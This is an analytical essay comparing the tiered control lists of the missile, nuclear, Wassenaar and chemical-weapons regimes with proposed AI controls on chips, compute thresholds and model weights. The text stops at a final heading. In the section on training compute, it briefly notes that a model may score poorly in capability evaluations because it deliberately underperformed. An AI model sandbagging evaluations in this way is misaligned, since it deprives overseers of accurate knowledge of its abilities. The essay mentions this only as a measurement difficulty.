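# Tiered control lists of the missile, nuclear and Wassenaar export regimes as models for AI

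## Control lists, supplier groups and the chemical treaty's three schedules

Export controls are laws that require a company or laboratory to get an export licence from the government before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons as well as dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons uses. For example, a machine tool that shapes car parts may also shape parts of a uranium centrifuge. Governments publish control lists, which name the goods, software and technology that need a licence.

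An exporter first compares its product with the entries on the list. If the product matches one, the exporter applies to a national licensing authority and states what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use. The authority grants the licence, attaches conditions to it or refuses. For most dual-use goods in the United States, this authority is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. Governments usually sort the entries on a list into tiers, and applications for top-tier items face a stricter test, or trigger more reporting, than those for lower-tier items.

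When a country relies only on its own control list, a buyer it turns away can try a supplier in another country. Exporting states have therefore formed supplier regimes, informal groups that apply a common list and common guidelines through national law, without a binding treaty. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI counts four, all of which work by consensus. Many non-member states copy their lists, and the European Union bases its own export control law on them. One regime covers missiles, another nuclear goods, and a third conventional arms and related dual-use items. The fourth, the Australia Group, covers chemical and biological items and works alongside a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The CWC has its own tiers, three lists of chemicals called schedules.

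Governments already apply this kind of licensing to AI hardware. Since 2018 the United States has increasingly restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China, and SIPRI notes that these restrictions often went beyond the regimes' lists. They also single out a rival, whereas the regimes' controls apply whatever the destination. AI controls have so far adopted the regimes' licensing without their membership or neutrality, so it remains unclear how much of the older structure would carry over, and to which parts of AI.

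### Three supplier regimes

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) dates from 1987, when the G7 countries agreed to restrain exports of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. In 1992 the members extended this aim to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. The MTCR now has 35 members, including Russia, which joined in 1995, and India, which joined in 2016. It has no formal secretariat; France circulates the documents. Its control list covers drones as well as rockets and has two tiers, Category I and Category II, with the greatest restraint applied to Category I exports. Any country may follow the guidelines without joining, and members have no right to buy missile technology from one another.

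The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which showed that a state could misuse technology it had imported for peaceful purposes. Seven suppliers met in London the next year: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They published guidelines in 1978, and the group then lay idle until 1991, according to its own account, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The group is a precedent for Cold War rivals agreeing on what neither of them should sell. It now has 48 participating governments, including Russia and China, and is the only one of the four regimes that China has joined. It keeps a trigger list of items made especially for nuclear use and a second list of dual-use items, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What is the difference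 between the Part 1 and Part 2 Guidelines* explains.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, succeeded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), a group of 17 states, mostly NATO members, that kept strategic technology from communist countries from 1950 to 1994. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, describes COCOM in its profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* as a body without a treaty or charter. In November 1993 its members decided that a list aimed at the East had lost its purpose, and they closed the committee in March 1994. They kept using its lists at home while they negotiated a successor, and in 1995 they brought Russia and four other formerly communist states into the talks. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) record that 33 founding states gave final approval in July 1996 and that operations began that September. India became the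 42nd member in December 2017.

Wassenaar's stated purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and related dual-use goods, and its founding text says it targets no state or group of states. Members report certain transfers and refusals to one another. Its Dual-Use List contains two smaller annexes, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List, which carry heavier reporting duties. An alliance that no longer exists drew up the lists, and its targets included Russia, which now has a say in what goes on them.

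### The three schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC bans chemical weapons outright. It also set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to check that states comply. Checking is difficult because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, so the schedules set out where inspectors should look and how closely.

The treaty assigns chemicals to its three schedules mainly by how toxic they are or how close they are to a weapon in the chain of production, whether anyone has used them as weapons, and how much of them legitimate industry makes. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* presents these criteria as guidelines for negotiators to weigh, with no numerical cut-off. Schedule 1, which includes the nerve agent sarin, covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use that states have developed or used as weapons, that resemble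 such chemicals, or that are one step from becoming one. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and important precursors (ingredients) that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol, which can be made into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that also pose a risk but that industry may produce in bulk.

The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) reflect a compromise between how dangerous a chemical is and how much controlling it would disrupt trade. Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, yet it is only in Schedule 3, because plastics manufacturers need it in large quantities. Any tiered list for AI chips would have to strike a similar compromise.

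The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* bases duties on a chemical's schedule and states them in weights. A state may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, such as testing gas masks. Each country normally produces them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. States may also approve other sites that make up to 10 kg a year each, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for research or medicine need not declare it.

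The treaty does not cap how much of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical a company may make, but above one threshold the company's government must declare the site to the OPCW, and above a higher one the site becomes liable to inspection. The table gives both thresholds, along with the notice periods and time limits in the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

| Tier | Example | Declare above | Inspect above | Notice | Longest inspection |
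|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Nearly all production | Any declared facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2A* | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2A | Amiton, a pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

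The weights are annual amounts. For Schedule 2, they count what a plant produces, processes or consumes, and they cover the past three years and the coming one. For Schedule 3, they count only production, over the past year and the coming one. Inspectors at a Schedule 3 site mainly check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there.

The treaty also limits routine inspections to two a year at any Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 site. A country's yearly total for Schedule 3 sites and sites producing the unlisted chemicals described below may not exceed three plus 5 per cent of the such sites it declares, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 of these sites would therefore face at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 at most 20.

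Two further provisions cover what the schedules miss. First, governments must declare plants that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals, even if none of their products is on a schedule, because their equipment could make more dangerous chemicals. The threshold is 200 tonnes a year for a site, or 30 tonnes of a single chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Second, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, at 12 hours' notice. According to the UK government's guide, no state had ever used this power. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon does not depend on the schedules either, so a toxic chemical that is on none of them is still a weapon if someone intends to use it as one.

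### Transfers abroad and activity at home

The main difference between the two models is that the CWC limits what happens inside its members' borders, with checks by foreign inspectors, while a supplier regime limits only what its members send abroad. India and France, for example, can build as many long-range missiles as they like without breaching the MTCR. The CWC also restricts trade, but in support of a ban that already applies at home. States may send Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals only to other members, and for sales of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members they must obtain a certificate stating how the buyer will use them.

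The models also differ in who decides on transfers. Under Wassenaar's founding text, the choice to approve or refuse a transfer is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". The NSG takes no collective decisions on licences, and the MTCR has no provisions of its own for compliance or verification. When doubts arise about an export, MTCR members consult each other bilaterally. The NSG comes closest to the CWC, because an export from its trigger list obliges the buyer to accept safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the sale does not subject the seller to inspection.

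The most capable AI models come from a few companies in the United States and China. An export list can slow the spread of chips or finished models from those countries to others, but it does not affect what an American or Chinese laboratory trains at home with hardware it already has.

### What an AI list could name

Five kinds of AI item are candidates for a control list. Chips are the specialised processors that train and run models. Chip-making equipment includes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. A cluster is a large group of chips, often many thousands, linked to work as one computer. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and model weights are the resulting numbers, stored as a file. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

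Only some of the things an AI control list might cover resemble the goods on the existing lists. Chips and lithography machines are physically shipped across borders, where customs officers can find them. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, proposes working with partner states to extend American restrictions on chip-making machines to those states' exports. Model weights cross borders as copied files, so the most similar existing controls are those on software and technical data. A computing cluster can stay where it is while a customer abroad rents time on it over the internet. A training run is an activity that never crosses a border, so it looks more like chemical production than a missile part.

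Two measures are mainly used to sort these items, and they follow decades of earlier computing measures. The first is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The second is total processing performance (TPP), which the US chip rules use to measure chips. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip handles.

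Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it can perform 624 trillion, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because its arithmetic is less precise. A thousand A100s running at peak speed for 30 days would perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, as would ten thousand in three days. Real training runs reach only part of that speed.

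Total processing performance (TPP) is a property of the chip, like a missile's range, and an official can read it off a data sheet before the chip ships. Training compute accumulates over time, like a chemical plant's output in tonnes, so somebody has to declare it or measure it on site. Choosing TPP as the measure therefore favours export control lists, while choosing training compute favours the chemical treaty's system of declarations and inspections.

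Any tiered list, whether of missiles, chemicals or chips, has to settle what puts an item in a tier, what duties follow, who decides particular cases, and how the tiers change as the technology does. The CWC sorts chemicals by toxicity, past use and commercial use, and applies caps, declarations and inspections to them. Each government regulates its own industry, and an international body checks the result. Changes to the schedules go through a treaty procedure, and the first additions to Schedule 1 took effect in June 2020, 23 years after the treaty entered into force. Few people would expect a threshold for AI chips to stay useful for even six years.

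## How the missile regime sets its top tier: 500 kg carried 300 km

The MTCR puts any complete rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km in Category I, its upper tier. The same test applies to ballistic missiles, satellite launchers, research rockets, cruise missiles and target drones, whatever their name or purpose. NASA's export-control slide *MTCR Scope* summarizes the rule as "capability regardless of name/kind".

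Members judge the whole system in this way because a rocket built for one job can do another. The MTCR acknowledges that the technology in a satellite launcher is virtually identical to that in a ballistic missile. Even so, Bowen (1997) reports in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that the United States needed some 18 months to get the other G7 governments to accept controls on launchers. The test also applies to defensive rockets. Richard Speier notes in *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* that Israel's Arrow interceptor exceeds the threshold, and that several countries based offensive missiles on the Soviet SA-2 air defence missile.

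Manned aircraft are the big exception, though many carry far more than 500 kg much further than 300 km. When the G7 announced the regime in 1987, a Reagan administration official argued that missiles offered more speed and surprise, and that the aircraft market could not feasibly be controlled as tightly because it was decades old and worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The top tier therefore reflects what suppliers thought they could control as well as what they feared.

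### Where the two numbers came from

Speier helped negotiate the regime and worked on it at the US Defense Department for ten years. He explains that 500 kg is "the mass of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon", and that 300 km is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where the negotiators thought nuclear war was likely. Bowen adds that the negotiators were thinking mainly of the Middle East.

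Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, cites a Canadian government release with a slightly different account. The release gives the same reason for the weight, that new nuclear states would probably start with heavy, crude bombs. But it relates 300 km to the distances in most likely theatres of nuclear conflict, and adds that the figure was convenient, workable and achievable as a basis for international controls. The last reason is less neat than Speier's but probably just as true. The United States needed from late 1982 to 1987 to get the G7 to agree (Speier 1995, *The Missile Technology Control Regime*), so a number that all seven governments could accept was useful in itself.

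The negotiators chose 500 kg and 300 km by working backwards from a particular weapon and kind of war. The mass of a crude nuclear bomb and the distance between two capitals do not change from year to year, and the threshold has stayed the same since 1987.

### Range, payload and the trade between them

Speier complains that scholars and officials often misunderstand the regime because they read its Guidelines and skip its Annex, the control list. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the maximum distance a system can travel in stable flight, measured over the Earth's surface. Officials calculate it from the design, assuming full tanks and no wind. For a rocket they use the trajectory that takes it furthest, and for a drone the one-way distance on the most fuel-efficient flight. They disregard operating restrictions and the reach of the radio link,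 so a drone that could fly 600 km on a full tank counts as a 600 km drone even if its operator loses contact after 150 km.

Payload means all the mass a system can carry or deliver, except what keeps it flying. If a missile releases a re-entry vehicle, the section that protects the warhead on its way back through the atmosphere, the payload includes that section, its guidance equipment and its decoys. A missile with a 400 kg warhead may therefore have a payload of more than 500 kg.

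A missile can trade payload for range, because it flies further on the same fuel with a lighter load. Members have agreed to take this trade-off into account when they review an export. A missile's tier therefore depends on how far it would fly with a 500 kg payload, not on its advertised range and payload.

A hypothetical missile advertised as carrying 800 kg for 280 km looks safely below the 300 km line. Its structure and engine weigh 1,200 kg, it burns 2,580 kg of propellant, and its effective exhaust speed is 2,000 metres per second. A rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its launch mass divided by its mass when the propellant runs out. For this missile, that is 2,000 × ln(4,580 / 2,000), or about 1,657 metres per second. Without air resistance, its maximum range is roughly the square of that speed divided by the acceleration of gravity (9.81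 m/s²), which gives 280 km.

With a 500 kg warhead, the two masses fall to 4,280 kg and 1,700 kg, the final speed rises to about 1,847 metres per second, and the range becomes 348 km. The missile then belongs in Category I, although only its warhead has changed. Cutting the load to 700 kg would be enough to reach 300 km.

According to Bowen, US officials claimed in the early 1990s that China's M-11 missile, which had a stated range of 280 km, could fly more than 300 km with a smaller warhead while still carrying over 500 kg. The Chinese leadership disagreed. The Soviet Scud-B also had a range of 280 km with its standard warhead of about a tonne, but Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, counts countries that still hold Scuds among the owners of Category I missiles.

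Extra fuel can also put a missile in the top tier. Officials assume full tanks, so a seller gains nothing by shipping a missile with half-empty ones. Larger tanks are harder to deal with because they make a different missile. In the invented example, another 136 kg of propellant, about 5 per cent more, would carry the full 800 kg to 300 km if the bigger tank added no weight. North Korea lengthened and widened the Scud's body to hold more propellant, and Xu and Hanham (2021) cite an estimate that the resulting missile can carry 500 kg about 1,000 km. To guard against such changes, members rely partly on a promise from the buyer's government that nobody will modify the item without the seller's consent.

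A limit on range alone would be much weaker. In 2017 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, told the Revolutionary Guard to keep its missiles within 2,000 km. The Insider reports that experts expected the Khorramshahr missile, which had a very heavy warhead, to fly farther than that with a lighter one.

Some systems are hard to classify even with set thresholds for payload and range. Hypersonic glide vehicles are launched by rocket, then glide and manoeuvre towards the target, and SIPRI (2022) found some ambiguity over when they belong in Category I and when in Category II. The thresholds have also caused difficulties with drones. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020) describes an American effort to reform the controls on one class of them.

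### Smaller systems and systems with a Category I part

Category II, the lower tier, also includes complete systems. Its Item 19 lists every rocket and drone that can fly at least 300 km but does not qualify for Category I. This rule has no minimum payload, so a drone that carries a 20 kg camera for 300 km is on the list. Item 19 also lists drones of any range that can fly autonomously or beyond the operator's sight and that have, or are designed to take, a spraying system holding more than 20 litres. Some crop-dusting drones fit that description. Governments normally review Category II exports case by case, while Category I exports face a strong presumption of denial.

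Category I also includes major subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets. Any system that contains one counts as Category I, even if it cannot carry 500 kg for 300 km. Without this rule, a supplier could export a controlled guidance set by building it into a short-range rocket. The rule does not apply if nobody can separate, remove or duplicate the part, because the buyer then gets only the rocket.

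### The 1993 extension to chemical and biological weapons

The members extended the regime beyond nuclear delivery because inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for a variety of missiles. The 500 kg threshold was of little help against these warheads because, as Ozga points out, they fit on small rockets well below it. The wider purpose took effect on 7 January 1993, when the U.S. Government's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers* (1993) replaced the 1987 version. Spector traces Item 19 to the same round of changes.

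The revised Guidelines also extended the strong presumption of denial to any missile that a government judges is intended to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whatever its size and even if it is not on the list. The same applies to any listed item, including a Category II component. The judgement must rest on "all available, persuasive information", and officials weigh factors such as the buyer's missile and space programmes and its assurances about use.

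Bowen concludes that the regime thus came to focus on the buyer's intention, regardless of range and payload. That goes a little too far, because a Category I missile still faces a strong presumption of denial whatever its purpose. Intention matters most below the Category I threshold, where exporters can't rely on a number alone. A manufacturer can work out range and payload from its own drawings, but judging intent requires intelligence about the buyer, which two governments may interpret differently.

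### Training compute as the AI counterpart

Legislators setting thresholds for whole AI systems have mostly used training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for "frontier" models at 10²⁶ FLOP. At peak speed, about 12,400 Nvidia A100 chips would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, and about 124,000 would perform 10²⁶.

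Both laws impose duties on developers and are not export controls. BIS, the US export control agency, used 10²⁶ in a January 2025 rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some unpublished models, but announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it roughly tracks capability among models from the same period. But it measures what a developer puts into a model, so it is closer to a missile's launch weight than to its range. Heavier missiles usually fly further, so a control list based on launch weight would catch many of the right ones, but it would miss improvements in design. If the invented missile's exhaust were 3.5 per cent faster, it would carry its 800 kg to 300 km with no change in launch weight.

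Better algorithms let a model reach the same ability with less compute, much as faster exhaust lets a rocket carry the same payload equally far with less propellant. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in the third year, when a model that has it would fall below both the Californian and European thresholds. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same ability, while developers, who train ever larger models, have a reason to ask for a higher one. The missile negotiators never faced this problem, because they based the payload limit on the weight of a crude nuclear bomb, which does not fall every year.

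Both laws try to stop developers from avoiding the threshold by training a model in stages. California adds the compute for later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) to that of the original run. The preamble to the European law also includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. These provisions resemble the missile regime's rule that officials assume full tanks. They do not cover compute that a user applies after training has finished.

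An operator can let a model reason for much longer before it answers, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem in 2 per cent of independent attempts and the user can check the answers, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. This takes a hundred times as much compute as a single attempt, but no additional training compute. Repeated attempts help less when answers are hard to check, and they do not help with problems the model can never solve.

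A missile's tanks limit how much fuel it can burn, so "fully fuelled" has a definite meaning. A copied model has no such limit on compute, because the buyer supplies the chips and chooses how long to run them. To judge a model by its maximum capability, officials would first have to decide how much run-time compute to assume.

A closer counterpart to range and payload might therefore be how hard a task the system can complete and how many tasks it can work on at once. An operator with a fixed number of chips can trade one for the other, by running a thousand copies briefly or ten copies for a hundred times as long. A threshold would need a figure for each and an assumed supply of chips. Officials would judge the system at the most dangerous combination of the two.

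This idea is hard to apply because a model's abilities are hard to measure. Engineers can calculate a missile's range from its design, but nobody can yet determine a model's abilities from its architecture and training compute. Evaluators have to test for them, and a model may score poorly only because the prompts were bad or because it deliberately underperformed. Training compute is therefore more useful for choosing which models to test than for setting the threshold.

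The European law already leaves some room for this. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it does not present the risks the law is meant to address, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold after considering factors such as its abilities and number of users. Like the 1993 missile clause, this second power covers systems that fall below the numerical threshold. But the Commission assesses the model and its reach, whereas the missile clause depends on what a particular buyer intends to do. For a general-purpose model with millions of users, there may be no single intention to judge.

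## Strong presumption of denial and case-by-case review

An item's tier determines the answer licensing officials give an exporter unless something persuades them otherwise. Under the MTCR's Guidelines, the short text that accompanies its control list, members still show restraint over every transfer of a listed item and consider each one case by case, so a request for a ballistic missile formally gets the same individual review as a request for a gyroscope.

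### What the missile Guidelines require

Members are strictest about production facilities. They will not authorise, "until further notice", the transfer of any facility for producing Category I items, whatever the buyer promises. The Guidelines make no exception for allies.

Other Category I items face the strong presumption of denial. Members may approve a sale only on "rare occasions", and only if both governments take on obligations. The buyer's government must give binding undertakings to use the item only for its stated purpose, and to get the supplier's consent before modifying or copying it or passing on the item, a copy or a derivative. The supplier's government must take responsibility for all the steps needed to ensure the item is used only for that purpose.

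The Guidelines set no number for "rare" and leave each decision to the supplier government's "sole and sovereign judgement". If a member approved twenty such sales in a year, its partners might think it careless, but they could not use the text to prove it wrong.

Officials weigh the same six factors for every item in either tier. They consider the risk of spreading nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the aims and abilities of the buyer's missile and space programmes, and how much the item could help the buyer develop a delivery system. They also assess the end use, any relevant multilateral agreements, and the risk that terrorists get hold of the item. No factor has a set weight. The factors do not include jobs, alliances or the chance that a competitor will make the sale, although all three came up when American officials wanted to sell more drones.

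Suppose an air force outside the regime asks a manufacturer in a member state for twelve surveillance drones that carry 600 kg over 1,500 km, twenty smaller ones that carry 40 kg over 1,000 km, and an assembly line for the larger model. The manufacturer applies to its own government for permission to export all three.

Officials refuse the assembly line outright. They also presume denial for the large drones, but the foreign ministry may argue for an exception because the buyer is a close partner with no missile programme. If it succeeds, the two governments settle the undertakings before anything ships. The small drones are in Category II, so officials have no default answer. They might ask whether the buyer is developing cruise missiles and whether the drone's engine and autopilot would help. If so, they need assurances from the buyer's government about use, copying and resale before they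 can approve the sale. If intelligence shows that the buyer plans to fit the small drones with nerve agent sprayers, the strong presumption of denial applies to them too.

Governments have made exceptions to the presumption of denial. The United States has exported Category I drones to France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). All four buyers belong to the MTCR, which probably made it easier for the exporting and importing governments to meet their obligations.

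Governments sometimes disagree about whether a sale needs an exception. France and the United Kingdom sold the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile, the Black Shaheen, and said its range was under 300 km, calculated at sea level. American officials calculated a range of more than 400 km at altitude and considered the sale a violation. The regime's members then standardised the calculation in 2002, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2020).

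### American drones and the top tier

The next dispute was about policy, and the members handled it differently. At their 2017 plenary the United States presented a paper on easing drone exports. In March 2018 it proposed moving drones below a certain top speed into Category II, and suggested a method for determining that speed and a definition of a cruise missile. The proposal left cruise missiles, complete production facilities and the technology for making complete systems under the existing rules. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, said in July 2020 that his government had repeatedly adjusted the proposal to meet partners' concerns.

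MTCR members had still not agreed to change the list when the Trump administration announced, on 24 July 2020, that it would treat "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones as Category II, the lower tier, if they could not fly faster than 800 km/h. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* gives the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk as examples. The policy applied only to American export reviews, and the drones stayed in Category I on the MTCR's list. BIS wrote the change into its own rules for dual-use exports in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept the policy.

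In a January 2025 memorandum, President Biden told agencies to be more flexible about exporting certain Category I military missiles, drones and space launch vehicles to partners with strong export controls, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*. The memorandum still excluded complete production facilities that would let the buyer make a Category I system independently.

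On 15 September 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. It now considers each sale case by case under its general arms transfer policy, with non-proliferation as one factor. Reuters (2025) reported that the change opened the way to selling Saudi Arabia more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones. The 2020 policy had moved slower drones down a tier, whereas the 2025 policy takes drone sales out of the missile framework. The US government still wanted to increase drone exports in August 2026, according to *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026), published by the German outlet Defence Network.

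Ford defended the 2020 change, arguing that many drones technically meet the Category I definition but pose nothing like the nuclear threat the regime was meant to prevent. He wrote that the MTCR is "gravely out of date" for these drones. The exemption for manned aircraft supports his argument, since an F-16 can carry more than a Reaper.

Supporters also argue that if a buyer can get a similar drone elsewhere, an American refusal mostly affects which country earns the money and trains the pilots. Press and expert reports name China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters of Category I drones, although an Emirati official told the Congressional Research Service in 2018 that his country neither made nor exported them. The Washington Institute (2025), a think tank, welcomed the September change but noted that the administration had not yet set out clear principles on which drones it would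 sell to whom.

Critics worry that a buyer could convert a large drone into a cruise missile or use it to spread chemical or biological agents. RAND, an American research institute, played down the conversion risk in reports from 2014 and 2018. The speed limit gives some protection against conversion, because faster vehicles generally make better delivery systems, but much less against spraying, which a slow aircraft can do adequately.

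The precedent is probably the better objection to relaxing the drone rules, though it worries arms controllers more than sellers who would copy the policy. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in February 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimise a later decision to relax them for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Seven years later, Biden's memorandum eased American policy on some Category I missiles. This doesn't show that the drone policy caused the later change, since the White House also wanted to strengthen allied defences and streamline the arms trade, but Van Diepen's warning looks more credible now than it did in 2018.

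### AI chips for China

American chip rules use the missile regime's terms, but treat "case-by-case" review and a "presumption of denial" as alternatives. Until January 2026, an application to sell China an advanced AI chip faced a presumption of denial. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 per cent fee for the US government, according to a law-firm summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new licensing policy into effect on 15 January.

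Chips qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000, their memory bandwidth (the rate at which they exchange data with memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and they were on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The TPP limit is about four times the A100's score and just above the MI325X's, whose peak speed of about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives a TPP of roughly 20,900. BIS seems to have set its limits to fit products that the president had already decided to sell, whereas the MTCR's negotiators worked back from the weight of a crude bomb.

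The exporter must meet many conditions, which differ from the missile regime's in who makes the promises and what those promises cover.

| | MTCR exception for a Category I item | US review of qualifying chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Default answer | Refusal | None |
| Who gives assurances | The buyer's government | The exporter, partly on information from the buyer |
| Limit on quantity | None | Half the total TPP of the same chip shipped to US customers |
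| Effect on supply at home | Not a factor | No delays for US customers and no diversion of chip-making capacity |
| Independent testing | Not required | A US laboratory with no stake in the sale tests each shipment, by sample if it chooses |
| Copies and derivatives | No transfer without the supplier's consent | Cloud providers may not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission |

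The quantity limit has no counterpart in the missile Guidelines. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers since the chip's launch, it could send up to 500,000 to China in total, and the allowance would grow with every further American sale. Such a limit preserves a lead over China in one product but does not cap how much computing power China acquires.

Faster chips and shipments to China from third countries still face a presumption of denial. So do sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A Chinese company can therefore get a case-by-case review for a data centre in Shanghai but faces a presumption of denial for the same chips in Singapore. In November 2026 BIS also restricted chips for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies,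 as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

BIS justified the January change as a way to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Critics argued that it would help China. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

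Approvals followed quickly. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that normally stay confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had not necessarily refused the rest, since some applications may have been pending.

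The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War has designated as Chinese military companies. The January rule bars military users as the Commerce Department defines them, so these approvals did not necessarily break it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals began in December 2025. If so, the president's announcement had more effect on the first licences than the presumption of denial, which was still in the rules.

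Far fewer chips reached China, at least at first. The BIS tables, from May 2026, list the approved chips as not shipped. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. China also controlled imports, and by August it was letting in H200s under case-by-case licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

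### What a default answer achieves

A presumption of denial discourages applications, because companies rarely submit one they expect to be denied. BIS estimated that the January rule would bring in 100 more applications a year, since "industry is more likely to submit licenses" under case-by-case review.

The default also determines which side must justify its position when agencies disagree. Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some approvals went ahead over other agencies' objections. A presumption of denial would have favored the objecting agencies. A determined agency head might still have overruled them, but he would have had to explain why each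 sale deserved an exception.

None of this stops a government that wants to change the default, since the other MTCR members can do little more than complain at the plenary. The United States, which reinterpreted the presumption, also has the strongest means of enforcing it, because American law allows sanctions on foreign suppliers of MTCR items and the United States has used them against China.

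Still, the shared rule seems to have slowed the United States down. American officials spent about three years seeking their partners' agreement on drones before acting alone, and five more years passed before the State Department began treating drones like fighter jets. The chip rule took effect 38 days after Trump announced the policy. BIS had no partners to persuade, and its export control statute did not require it to seek public comment first. Drones and chips differ in other ways, including how much the president cared, so the shared rule may explain only part of the difference in speed.

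Congress could write the American default into law, which would bind a president more firmly than a licensing policy but would not bind other supplier countries. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to give Congress a say over AI chip exports similar to the one it has over arms sales. The bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, praised the bill's "restricted" tier.

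### The factory ban applied to AI

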